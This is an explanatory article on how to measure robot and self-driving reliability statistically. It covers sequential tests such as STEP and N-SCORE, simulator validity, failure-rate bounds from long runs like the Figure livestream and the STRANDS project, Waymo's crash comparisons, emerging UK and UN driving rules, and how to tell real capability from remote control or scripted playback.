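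On the real robots, the team ran 50 trials for each combination of task, policy and condition. They grouped the trials into bundles in which every policy attempted the task once from the same starting arrangement. The order was random, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running. Between attempts, the evaluator moved the objects until the live camera image matched an overlaid picture of the starting arrangement.

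Bundles protect the comparison from gradual changes in the laboratory. If the evaluator ran one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, a change in sunlight could be mistaken for a difference between the policies. Within a bundle, both policies run in nearly the same light, and the random order stops either from always going first.

Evaluators also answered yes-or-no questions about each stage of the task. Other people then checked about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 trials, including some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3 per cent of cases and with the answers to individual questions in 6.3 per cent.

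The policy with broad training did better overall, and its advantage was clearer when conditions differed from those in training. On 16 simulated tasks from the broad training, it was significantly better on three under normal conditions and on ten when the team changed conditions such as lighting and textures. On five long tasks with real robots, the team could distinguish the policies by success rate on only two tasks, but by progress score on four.

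Even this study had weaknesses, which the team reported. After the experiments, they found a bug in how they had scaled some training data. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they ran a smaller simulated experiment and found that the bug had little effect under normal conditions. They also tested particular trained policies without measuring how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. Fifty trials of one policy can show how well that policy works, but a claim about the training method needs several policies trained the same way.

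The team corrected their significance tests for comparing several policies on a task, but not for repeating the comparison across many tasks. If all the policies were equally good and the tests were independent, a 5 per cent chance of finding a false difference on each of 16 tasks would mean a 56 per cent chance of finding at least one. A surprising result on a single task is therefore weaker evidence than the combined result.

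The TRI LBM Team could detect many of the effects only because they used larger samples than usual. They warned of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

### Better than the old policy, or good enough

The Toyota study compared policies to find which was better. A buyer usually wants to know whether a robot meets a pass line, which that comparison does not settle. The TRI LBM Team made their tasks hard enough for success rates of around 50 per cent, because they thought this would reveal differences between policies most clearly. Easier or harder tasks would have changed the rates, so a rate of 50 per cent in their study does not show that a robot is half as reliable as a household needs.

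Snyder, Hancock and colleagues give an extreme example from a simulated block-stacking task. One policy never succeeded in 500 trials, and another succeeded in 3 per cent. Using their test, they concluded after 225 trials of each policy that the second was better, but that policy would fail almost any pass line.

A policy can also meet the pass line without being shown to be better than its predecessor. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a policy succeeds in 38 of 50 trials, a lower bound on its true success rate is about 64 per cent. That policy has met a pass line of 60 per cent, however well the old one performed. It has not yet met a line of 70 per cent, although its observed rate is 76 per cent.

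Comparing two policies usually takes more trials than comparing one policy with a fixed threshold, because both success rates are uncertain. According to Gao and colleagues, an evaluator needs about 356 trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Large differences take far fewer trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues needed about 20 trials of each version to distinguish two versions of a towel-folding policy that succeeded in 56 and 92 per cent of trials. They could not distinguish two other policies with observed success rates of 68 and 76 per cent after 100 trials of each, and estimated that they would need to allow for about 500.

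### Stopping when the results look good

Robot trials happen one at a time, so evaluators can see how a test is going and may be tempted to stop when the results suit them. Suppose an evaluator plans 20 trials and requires 18 successes. A robot with a true success rate of 80 per cent will pass 21 per cent of the time. If the evaluator instead passes the robot after ten trials when it has at least nine successes, and otherwise continues to 20, still requiring 18 successes, the same robot will pass 41 per cent of the time because it has two chances to pass by luck.

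Adding trials after a disappointing result also makes a test easier to pass. Suppose an evaluator plans to require 59 trials without a failure to show that a robot succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. The robot fails once, so the evaluator extends the test to 93 trials, the right number for a plan that allowed one failure from the start. After a second failure they extend it to 124, and after a third to 153. A robot that succeeds exactly 95 per cent of the time would pass any one of these tests about 5 per cent of the time if it were planned in advance, but would pass the extended test about 11 per cent of the time.

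The error comes from using results to decide when to stop while calculating as if the number of trials had been fixed in advance. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues simulated this with Barnard's test, a standard method for comparing two success rates. The test exceeded its 5 per cent limit on false positives when they applied it repeatedly as results came in.

A sequential test avoids this by accounting for every point at which the evaluator might stop. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues devised one called STEP for comparing the success rates of two policies. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of wrongly declaring one policy better. STEP spreads that chance evenly over the possible stopping points and calculates beforehand which combinations of successes justify a decision at each one. If the evidence is still too weak for a decision after the maximum number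 of trials, the test ends without one.

Comparing the two towel-folding policies with STEP took 19 trials of each when the maximum was 50. Raising the maximum to 500 allowed the evaluator to continue for much longer if necessary, but added only four trials of each, for a total of 23.

### N-SCORE, step by step

STEP works only with trials scored as success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success: Sample-Efficient and Statistically Rigorous Robot Policy Comparison* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, March 2026) introduces N-SCORE, which extends the approach to progress scores. Xu and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Success* is a different paper.

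N-SCORE keeps a running number that measures the evidence that the new policy is better:

1. The evaluator chooses α, the largest acceptable chance of declaring the new policy better when it isn't, and a maximum number of trials. The evidence, X, starts at 1.
2. Each policy attempts the task once and receives a score from 0 to 1.
3. The evaluator multiplies X by 1 + s × (new score − old score), where s is a stake between 0 and 1.
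4. If X has reached 1/α, the test ends with the verdict that the new policy is better. Otherwise the evaluator runs another pair, up to the maximum.

With α at 0.05, the evidence has to reach 20. The example below uses invented scores and a fixed stake of 0.8:

| Pair | Old policy | New policy | Multiply by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.40 | 2.07 |
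| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.64 | 2.85 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.40 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.64 | 6.55 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.56 | 10.22 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.24 | 12.68 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.64 | 20.79 |

The evidence passes 20 after the tenth pair, so the test ends there.

The method works like a series of bets on the new policy, starting with one dollar. If the new policy's average score is no higher than the old one's, the bets do not make money on average. The expected balance is then at most $1, even if the gambler stops on reaching $20, so the chance of reaching $20 cannot exceed 1 in 20. This holds however often the gambler checks the balance, so the evaluator can look at the evidence after every pair.

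The guarantee requires independent trials, and the evaluator must set each stake before seeing the scores it applies to. A high stake makes the evidence grow quickly when the new policy does well and shrink quickly when it does badly. With a stake of 1, a single pair in which the old policy scored 1 and the new one 0 would permanently reduce the evidence to zero. N-SCORE therefore adjusts the stake using the results of earlier pairs.

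A policy that is no better has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that a policy that has passed is no better can be higher, although the formula in the paper's main theorem applies the 5 per cent limit to that chance. Suppose only 10 of 100 new policies are real improvements, and the test detects 80 per cent of those. It will pass eight real improvements and, at the full 5 per cent rate, between four and five of the other 90, so more than a third of the passes will be wrong.

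The same calculation can test a robot against a pass line if the line replaces the old policy's score. For a line of 0.9 and a stake of 1, each success multiplies the evidence by 1.1 and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. The robot would need 32 successes in a row for the evidence to reach 20, and about 24 more to make up for each failure. With a smaller stake, each failure would reduce the evidence less, but the robot would need a longer run of successes to reach 20.

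### Why progress scores can separate policies sooner

In the ten pairs above, the old policy never finished the task and the new one finished it four times. If the evaluator had counted only successes, six of the pairs would have been ties, and the evidence would have reached only 1.8⁴, or 10.5. The test would have needed at least two more pairs. Progress scores helped because the new policy usually got further even when neither finished.

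Snyder, Badithela and colleagues found the same effect when they applied their method to results from the Toyota study. The comparison covered five simulated tasks, with 200 trials of each policy per task, and five real ones, with 50. These are the numbers of trials each method would have used:

| | Fixed number of trials | STEP, success only | N-SCORE, success only | N-SCORE, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
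| Simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 1,488 | 598 |
| Real tasks | 500 | 376 | 388 | 286 |

With progress scores, N-SCORE needed 70 per cent fewer simulated trials than the fixed number and 53 per cent fewer than STEP. On real robots, where trials cost the most, it needed 43 and 24 per cent fewer. The saving over a fixed-size test also depends on the size chosen. If the Toyota team had planned 30 real trials instead of 50, stopping early would have saved less.

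Most of the improvement over STEP came from using progress scores, since N-SCORE needed slightly more trials than STEP when both counted only successes. WSR, an older sequential method that can also use progress scores, needed 604 simulated trials and 260 real ones, about the same as N-SCORE. N-SCORE did better on data from RoboArena, the blind comparison across seven universities. It distinguished four policies in 1,419 trials, while WSR used 1,881 and could not separate one pair. In all, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues used more than 4,500 real trials and 2,000 simulated ones.

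Progress scores don't always help. The robot described earlier completes 19 of 20 steps but never starts the dishwasher. If a new policy always completes all 20, it scores only 0.05 higher in each pair, and with a stake of 0.8 the evidence takes 77 pairs to reach 20. If the evaluator counts only successes, it takes six. The evaluator has to choose the measure before the trials, because trying both and reporting the quicker one would give a useless policy two chances to pass.

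Recording how long each trial takes can also provide more information than recording only whether it succeeds. Arkhangelskiy timed four policies as they moved objects from one bin to another. By comparing the whole range of times, he could tell some similar policies apart with 25 to 30 trials per object. He estimated that a test based only on success would need 600 to 1,500 paired trials per object to detect a difference of five percentage points. But a difference in timing does not show which policy is better, because one may be faster while the other fails less often.

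With N-SCORE, ten trials of each policy were enough to show that the one with broad training made more progress on one simulated task. Ten trials can be enough to choose between two very different policies, but they leave a wide interval around the better one's success rate. A buyer who also wants to know whether that policy meets a pass line will usually need more trials of it.

### Trials in a simulator

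Simulated trials are quick to run, and a program can reset the scene exactly. Running 10,000 of them would measure a policy's success rate in the simulator to within about one percentage point. But if the simulator makes the task slightly too easy, that rate will overstate how often the policy succeeds in the real world, and more simulated trials won't correct the error.

Some simulators predict real results well. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from scans of the laboratory and videos of people handling the objects. They tested policies trained only on real data, using the same starting positions in simulation and in reality. Policies that did better in simulation generally did better in reality, on tasks such as packing a toy and threading a rope through a clip. Realistic visuals and realistic object motion both improved the predictions.

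Wang and colleagues found that, for all six policies, the average success rate in simulation was within five percentage points of the real one. The largest gap was for π0, which succeeded in 53.6 per cent of real trials and 58.1 per cent of simulated ones. With a pass mark of 55 per cent, it would have passed in the simulator but failed in the laboratory, although a gap that size could be due to chance. Because the simulated robot runs adapted versions of the policies, Wang and colleagues use the simulator to rank policies rather than to measure their real success rates.

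A mismatch can also come from the test rules. In the Toyota study, all the policies turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each trial at a time limit, while the person running the real robot decided when to stop. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real trials, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. Policies also did better in reality at putting a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table, but the team had not found out why.

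An evaluator can use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose they run 50 real trials and repeat each in the simulator from the same starting arrangement. They then take the success rate from thousands of other simulated trials and add the real success rate minus the simulated one in the 50 pairs. If the true success rate is 80 per cent and the two results disagree in 8 per cent of pairs, equally often in each direction, this estimate is about as precise as one from 100 real trials. If they disagree in 16 per cent of pairs, the simulation adds no precision, and if they disagree more often, the evaluator would do better to ignore it.

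The evaluator can also use the simulator to find starting positions where the robot often fails, then check those positions with real trials. They should report these trials separately, because a sample weighted towards hard cases will make the overall success rate look too low.

A simulator can only test for problems that someone has built into it. Wang and colleagues note that after they matched their simulator to the real robot, the two still differed in friction, sensor noise and how materials give under pressure. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* adds that accurately simulating a hand as it turns or shifts an object in its grip is hard. A simulation of the laboratory's old layout would also not have predicted that Kress-Gazit's shirt-folding robot would fail every trial after the room was rearranged.

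## Long runs with no natural end

A warehouse shift, a night patrol and a year of driving don't divide naturally into trials. The robot keeps working, and the evaluator counts what goes wrong and divides the total by the time or distance covered.

The failure rate is failures per hour of operation, or per mile. The mean time between failures is the inverse of the hourly rate, hours divided by failures. The mean time between interventions is hours divided by the number of times a person helped. A robot that runs for 100 hours, fails four times and needs help ten times has a failure rate of 0.04 per hour, a mean time between failures of 25 hours and a mean time between interventions of 10 hours.

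Failure rates are easier to compare than times between failures. Improving a robot from 10 hours between failures to 20 prevents 50 failures in every 1,000 hours. Improving it from 100 hours to 200 prevents only five, although the gain in hours is ten times as large. These measures also depend on what the evaluator counts as a failure.

### Robots that patrolled for weeks

In 2014 and 2015, a group of European universities ran mobile robots in an office building run by a security firm and in a care home in Vienna. The robots checked whether fire exits had been left open, guided visitors and gave residents information. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports two measures of how long the robots lasted.

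Total system lifetime is how long the robot stays available for autonomous work. It resets to zero if the robot has a failure it can't recover from, or if an expert steps in without the robot having asked for help. A robot that sat idle on its charger would score very well on this measure, so the researchers added a second, the autonomy percentage. This is the share of the robot's permitted working time, usually office hours, that it spent doing tasks. They note that neither measure shows how well the robot did those tasks.

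The longest run in 2014 lasted seven days. In 2015, after the team had made the software more robust, one robot ran for 28 days, which Hawes and colleagues believed was a record for an indoor robot that could do several kinds of task. The run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

The 28 days include nights and weekends. Suppose the robot was allowed to work eight hours each weekday, or 160 hours in all. At that deployment's autonomy percentage of 51, it would have spent about 82 hours on tasks.

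The two deployments of 2015 together lasted 1,499 hours and consisted of seven runs. Their average time between failures could be a month or less than two hours:

| What counts as a failure | Number | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the project's own software ended the run | 2 | 750 hours |
| Any technical fault ended the run | 6 | 250 hours |
| Anything ended the run | 7 | 214 hours |
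| The robot hit something and a person pushed it free | 177 | 8.5 hours |
| The robot got stuck in any way and recovered | 900 | 1.7 hours |

The seventh run ended when a decorator switched the robot off, and an engineer would reasonably leave that shutdown out. The 177 pushes don't affect total system lifetime, because the robot asked for help and anyone nearby could give it. Not counting them makes sense for a care home full of staff, but in an empty building at night the first collision would have ended the patrol.

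Hawes and colleagues compared their robots with the four CoBots, which had covered 1,006 kilometres in 1,280 hours over three years. The STRANDS robots covered only 116 kilometres but averaged 58 hours per run, while the CoBots, which couldn't charge themselves, averaged less than half an hour. Each project did better on the measure it had aimed for. Total system lifetime remained a goal in work after STRANDS. In *Sobi*, Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (2021) describe a guide robot they built with a monitoring system designed to extend it. They also reported the distance covered (66.6 kilometres) and the average travel time (5.5 hours per weekday) in a 16-day deployment, which shows that the robot was not just sitting on its charger.

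### What hours without a failure rule out

A robot with no failures has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true rate is probably higher. If the true rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without a failure is

P = e^(−λT)

If an agent fails independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is 3.0. After T hours without a failure, the evaluator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/T per hour. The same reasoning applies to separate trials, where 59 without a failure are needed to show a success rate of at least 95 per cent.

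| Hours without a failure | Rules out failures more frequent than |
|---|---|
| 8 | one per 2.7 hours |
| 24 | one per 8 hours |
| 200 | one per 67 hours |
| 672 (28 days) | one per 224 hours |
| 8,760 (a year) | one per 2,924 hours |

An eight-hour shift without a failure is weak evidence that a robot is reliable. A robot that fails once every eight hours on average would get through such a shift 37 per cent of the time. If a robot finishes a test without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is 3 divided by the hours tested. The 3 rises to 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. One failure in 200 hours, for example, rules out only rates above one per 42 hours.

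The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but machines wear out, so their failure rate often changes. If a cable in a robot's wrist always frays through after about 300 hours, a 200-hour run without failures won't reveal the problem. New machines can have the opposite problem, with many faults at first and fewer once engineers have fixed them. The STRANDS runs averaged 28 hours in 2014 and 214 hours in 2015, so a single failure rate for both years would not describe either year accurately.

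The formula also treats failures as independent. Two hundred robots running for one hour each give the same bound as one robot running for 200 hours. But none of the 200 would have needed a battery change, and all of them might share a software fault that appears only on the second day. Such a fault can cause many failures at once after a long period without any.

Finally, the conditions have to stay the same. A bound from one warehouse applies to another only if the parcels, lighting and floor are similar, and a software update makes the earlier hours weaker evidence. Evaluators can reduce these problems by testing several machines past the age at which parts usually wear out and reporting the hours for each software version separately.

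### The Figure livestream

On 13 May 2026, the robot maker Figure began livestreaming its humanoid robots sorting packages at its headquarters in San Jose. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, had accepted a challenge from Scott Walter, an industrial automation veteran, to run the robots for eight hours. According to Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026), Adcock promised "a full 8-hr shift at human performance levels" and said the robots were fully autonomous.

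Each robot had to find the barcode on a package, pick the package up, turn it label down and put it on a moving conveyor belt. Figure's control system, Helix-02, ran onboard the robots. When the eight hours ended, Adcock kept the broadcast going, citing "zero failures". OODA Loop reported at about 72 hours that the company planned to continue until a robot broke down.

Three robots took turns. Viewers named them Bob, Frank and Gary, and Figure gave them name tags, according to Live in the Future. Particle News reported that a fresh robot took over after the working robot had spent three to four hours on battery. Robots also diagnosed their own faults and walked off for maintenance while another continued. If a robot got stuck, Helix-02 could trigger a reset without a person's help, according to Noqta.

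The broadcast ended around 22 May, after about 200 hours. Human Progress, quoting the magazine Interesting Engineering, puts the total at nearly 250,000 packages "without experiencing a single hardware failure".

Reports during the run gave different package counts, mostly because they were written at different times. The rate works out at 2.8 to 2.9 seconds per package for eWeek's *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages*, Particle News's count of over 50,000 at 40 hours, OODA Loop's 88,000 at 72 hours and the final total. The counts for the first day differ slightly. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* cites Adcock's figure of more than 30,000 packages by Thursday morning, while OODA Loop gives just over 28,000 for 24 hours. The difference is too small to affect a verdict, but both numbers seem to come from the company, so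 an independent count from the video would be better evidence.

Particle News mentions that viewers and experts noticed pauses, slow movements and packages with the barcode facing the wrong way. Figure's task required barcodes to face down, so "zero failures" can't mean that every package was sorted correctly. The claim also changed between reports, from no failures to no hardware failures. Adcock described about 50 hours "without intervention" in a Bloomberg interview relayed by Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention*.

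Claims that a long run had no failures, no human interventions, and no stoppages are separate. A misplaced label is a failure, but it involves no intervention if nobody corrects it. A robot that walks off the line with a fault may need a person to repair it, even if the line keeps moving. Almost any long run is free of some kind of failure, so "zero failures" means little unless "failure" is defined.

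### Which verdicts the run supports

The run had no failures in 200 hours, if "failure" means that the sorting line stopped permanently. With 95 per cent confidence, such stoppages happen less than once per 67 hours. A warehouse that runs 4,000 hours a year could still have up to 60 a year. To show that the warehouse would have no more than one a year, Figure would need about 12,000 hours without a stoppage.

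Extending the run because it was going well doesn't weaken this bound, because a longer run gives the robot more chances to fail. The evaluator described earlier, who extended a test after each failure, gave a poor robot extra chances to pass. The bound of 3/T is wrong only if the robot has run without failing for more than three times its true average time between failures. The chance of that is 5 per cent, no matter when the evaluator decides to stop. A company could still mislead viewers by making many private attempts and publishing the best, but Figure announced this run as it began.

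The bound applies to the team of robots, not to each one. Suppose each of three robots breaks down once every 20 working hours on average and takes an hour to repair. In 200 hours the team would have about ten breakdowns, but the line would stop only if all three robots were broken at once, which would happen about once every 17,000 hours (ignoring time spent charging). A warehouse manager might care only about the line, but someone buying a single robot would learn little from the bound, especially as each of Figure's robots worked only about 67 hours if they shared the time equally.

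The run doesn't give an error rate for the packages, but an evaluator could estimate one from the video by choosing 1,000 packages at random and checking where each label ended up. If five were wrong, the error rate would be between about 0.2 and 1.2 per cent, or roughly 400 to 2,900 of the 250,000 packages.

The video also can't show who controlled the robots. People had accused Figure of relying heavily on teleoperation in earlier demonstrations, and Noqta describes the uncut broadcast as the company's implicit answer. Adcock said the system was not scripted and controlled the robots directly from camera images. An uncut broadcast is good evidence that nobody edited out poor performance, but a remote operator wouldn't appear in it. Ruling one out requires other checks, such as inspecting the robots' network connection.

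Two hundred hours with one conveyor belt is also poor evidence about other work. In September 2026, Figure reported tests of a newer system, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes the robots had never seen. In trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, the robots completed the whole task 56 per cent of the time (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

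### 275 million miles

The same formula gives much larger numbers for driving, because a car can drive for years without killing anyone. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

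Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not be enough for statistical conclusions about safety. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 90 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

Requiring no deaths at all is also a harsh rule for a large fleet. Cars that killed people half as often as human drivers do would still cause about six deaths in 1.1 billion miles. A fleet with six deaths would have to drive roughly that far to show that its death rate was below the human one.

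Testing for less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles because they are more common. Fortune gives 2.29 million injuries for about 3 trillion miles of US driving in 2013. At that rate, about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet was no worse than human drivers at avoiding injuries. But a fleet that causes few minor injuries may not be equally good at avoiding deaths, so the evaluator has to argue separately that a low injury rate implies a low death rate.

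### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's number. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
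| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is uncertain, but not enough to change the conclusion, because its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is only 15 per cent of 58.

This result doesn't answer RAND's question, because it combines deaths with serious injuries. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, 271.3 million miles would show only that the death rate was below 1.10 per 100 million miles, a limit slightly above RAND's target of 1.09.

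Comparing self-driving cars fairly with human drivers requires many decisions about what to count. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes, which involved 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it has to use the crashed-vehicle rate for human drivers too. Using the crash rate would make its cars look almost twice as bad.

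Police also never hear about many of human drivers' crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. Without this adjustment, its advantage for injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, but leaves out those in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data also exclude vehicles that nothing touched. If one of its taxis braked suddenly and two cars behind it swerved into each other, Waymo would not count the crash.

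The advantage also varies with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169.

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates also consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, for instance, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Five more serious crashes would reduce its advantage in that category from 95 to 86 per cent. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. The cities where it operates have little snow, and it can't yet adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

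Waymo did the analysis itself and has a great deal to gain from it, but outsiders can check much of it. The company publishes the data, bases its crash counts on reports it must file with the federal regulator, and uses peer-reviewed methods. Small errors in the benchmark could not explain a gap of 82 per cent. The results are strong evidence that the cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these cities, but much weaker evidence about snow, unmapped roads or another company's cars.

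The comparison also describes past performance, because Waymo accumulated these miles over several years and kept changing its software. Waymo therefore doesn't use it to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It makes that decision before each release using a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

### The careful and competent driver

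The average driver is a modest standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher one by requiring the government to write safety principles intended to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall.

The government published a draft in the June 2026 consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, behaving predictably and not disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. CMS, a law firm, gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for responses. The principles were still in draft at that point, so they did not yet govern any authorisation.

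The draft sets no numerical target, although some people had suggested one, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government replied that the first British fleets would be too small to produce statistically significant results, that human crash rates vary between types of road, and that some police data are unreliable. Crash figures would also arrive too late, because officials have to decide before the cars are on the road.

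Officials would instead judge how a vehicle drives, much as an examiner judges a learner. Britain's driving-test agency has already helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding standard, which would compare the vehicle with a driver good enough to enter driving-examiner training.

This approach assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers in tests will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. The assumption is reasonable for people, because examiners have watched millions of learners and know roughly how those who pass go on to drive. A new automated system has no such history. It might handle every junction perfectly and still have a rare fault that no human has, such as failing to recognise an overturned lorry.

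Some respondents wanted a higher standard than "careful and competent", since machines don't get tired or distracted. Others thought a higher standard would delay vehicles already safer than the average driver, and that people would die in crashes those vehicles would have avoided. The government agreed with the second group, partly because nobody had defined the higher standard. Waymo's record suggests the choice may matter less than it seems. If its injury rate is 18 per cent of the average driver's, careful drivers would be safer than Waymo only if their rate were even lower.

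In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a similar standard when it approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, record safety data and keep reporting on performance after the vehicles are in use. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver.

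UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but draft Regulation 185, under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, is taking longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. They have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect then unless more than a fifth of them do. It was therefore not in force in early December 2026, and could take effect at the end of January 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, belongs to a separate agreement, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

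Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers are asked to explain how they have defined a competent and careful driver, and no single method is presumed better than the others. This flexibility suits vehicles as different as a city taxi and a motorway lorry. But it also lets manufacturers propose the standard for their own products, so the approval authority needs enough expertise to reject a weak one.

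European Union regulation 2022/1426 requires an automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 kilometres per hour. An authority can check this on a test track in an afternoon. A footnote also suggests a limit for the whole system of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Proving through driving alone that a system meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years for a single vehicle. Manufacturers therefore have to support their claim to meet the limit with simulations, track tests and engineering arguments, and authorities have to approve vehicles before road data can confirm it.

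How soon monitoring can correct a wrong approval depends on which outcome is monitored. Suppose a country authorises 1,000 taxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year. At Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, they would have 10 or 11 crashes with serious injuries or deaths in the first year. If they had three or fewer, the authority could be fairly confident that they were safer than human drivers, because drivers at the benchmark rate would have so few less than 1 per cent of the time. The same fleet would have to drive for five and a half years without killing anyone to reach RAND's 275 million miles and support a similar conclusion about deaths.

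## Telling capability from scripts, remote control and memorised routines

A judge can score every dish correctly and still credit the robot with an ability it doesn't have. A person may be steering it from another room. The robot may be replaying recorded movements. Its policy may work only with the table and dishes in the test. Or the maker may have filmed fifty runs and published the only good one.

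| Explanation for a good run | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A person is in control | A record of every signal that reaches the robot, or a run with the connection cut |
| The robot is playing back recorded movements | A run in which someone moves an object after the robot has started |
| The policy has memorised the test setting | Runs with new objects, positions and instructions |
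| The maker chose the run from many | A complete list of runs, announced in advance |

An evaluator needs all four kinds of evidence. Moving a plate won't expose a hidden operator, who will reach for its new position, and a policy that has memorised the test kitchen will go undetected if the evaluator only inspects the network connection.

### Block's look-up machine

The most general argument for looking beyond the performance comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined a machine, often nicknamed "Blockhead", that holds a typed conversation by looking up every reply. The argument has four premises:

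1. In a test of fixed length, such as an hour of typing, only a finite number of different conversations are possible.
2. A large enough team could therefore list in advance every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible.
3. A machine that found an entry matching the conversation so far, and typed its next line, would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed.
4. This machine has no intelligence of its own, because a programmer thought of every clever reply.

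If the premises are true, even a reliable capacity for sensible behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how the machine produces the behaviour. A longer test doesn't help, because the team could write a longer list.

Block extended the argument to robots. A camera image has a limited number of dots, each with a limited number of shades, and Block argued that rounding the readings from a robot's other senses finely enough would not change its behaviour. The robot therefore has a finite number of possible sensory histories in an hour, and the team could list a response to each.

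Critics have mostly attacked the fourth premise or the practicality of the second. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Block defended the fourth premise with an example from chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance of the games is no evidence that Jones is brilliant.

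Block also compared the machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers because a person at the other end hears the questions. The machine's programmers never hear them, because they finished their work before the conversation began. Similarly, a robot run by a hidden operator needs a live connection, which an inspector can look for. A robot can play a recording without one, but the recording can't contain a response to something its makers didn't foresee.

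### How big the table would have to be

Suppose a robot receives one of 10 distinguishable inputs each second. After a minute there are 10⁶⁰ possible input sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth (about 10⁵⁰). For a ten-minute chore there are 10⁶⁰⁰. Real robots receive much more information. Even a picture of 10 by 10 black or white dots has about 10³⁰ versions.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted that Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table of memorised conversations, is logically possible, but argued that the test is still useful. He estimated that the table for a conversation of less than a minute would be too big to fit in the known universe. Any real machine that passes a longer test must therefore be doing something more compact than looking up replies.

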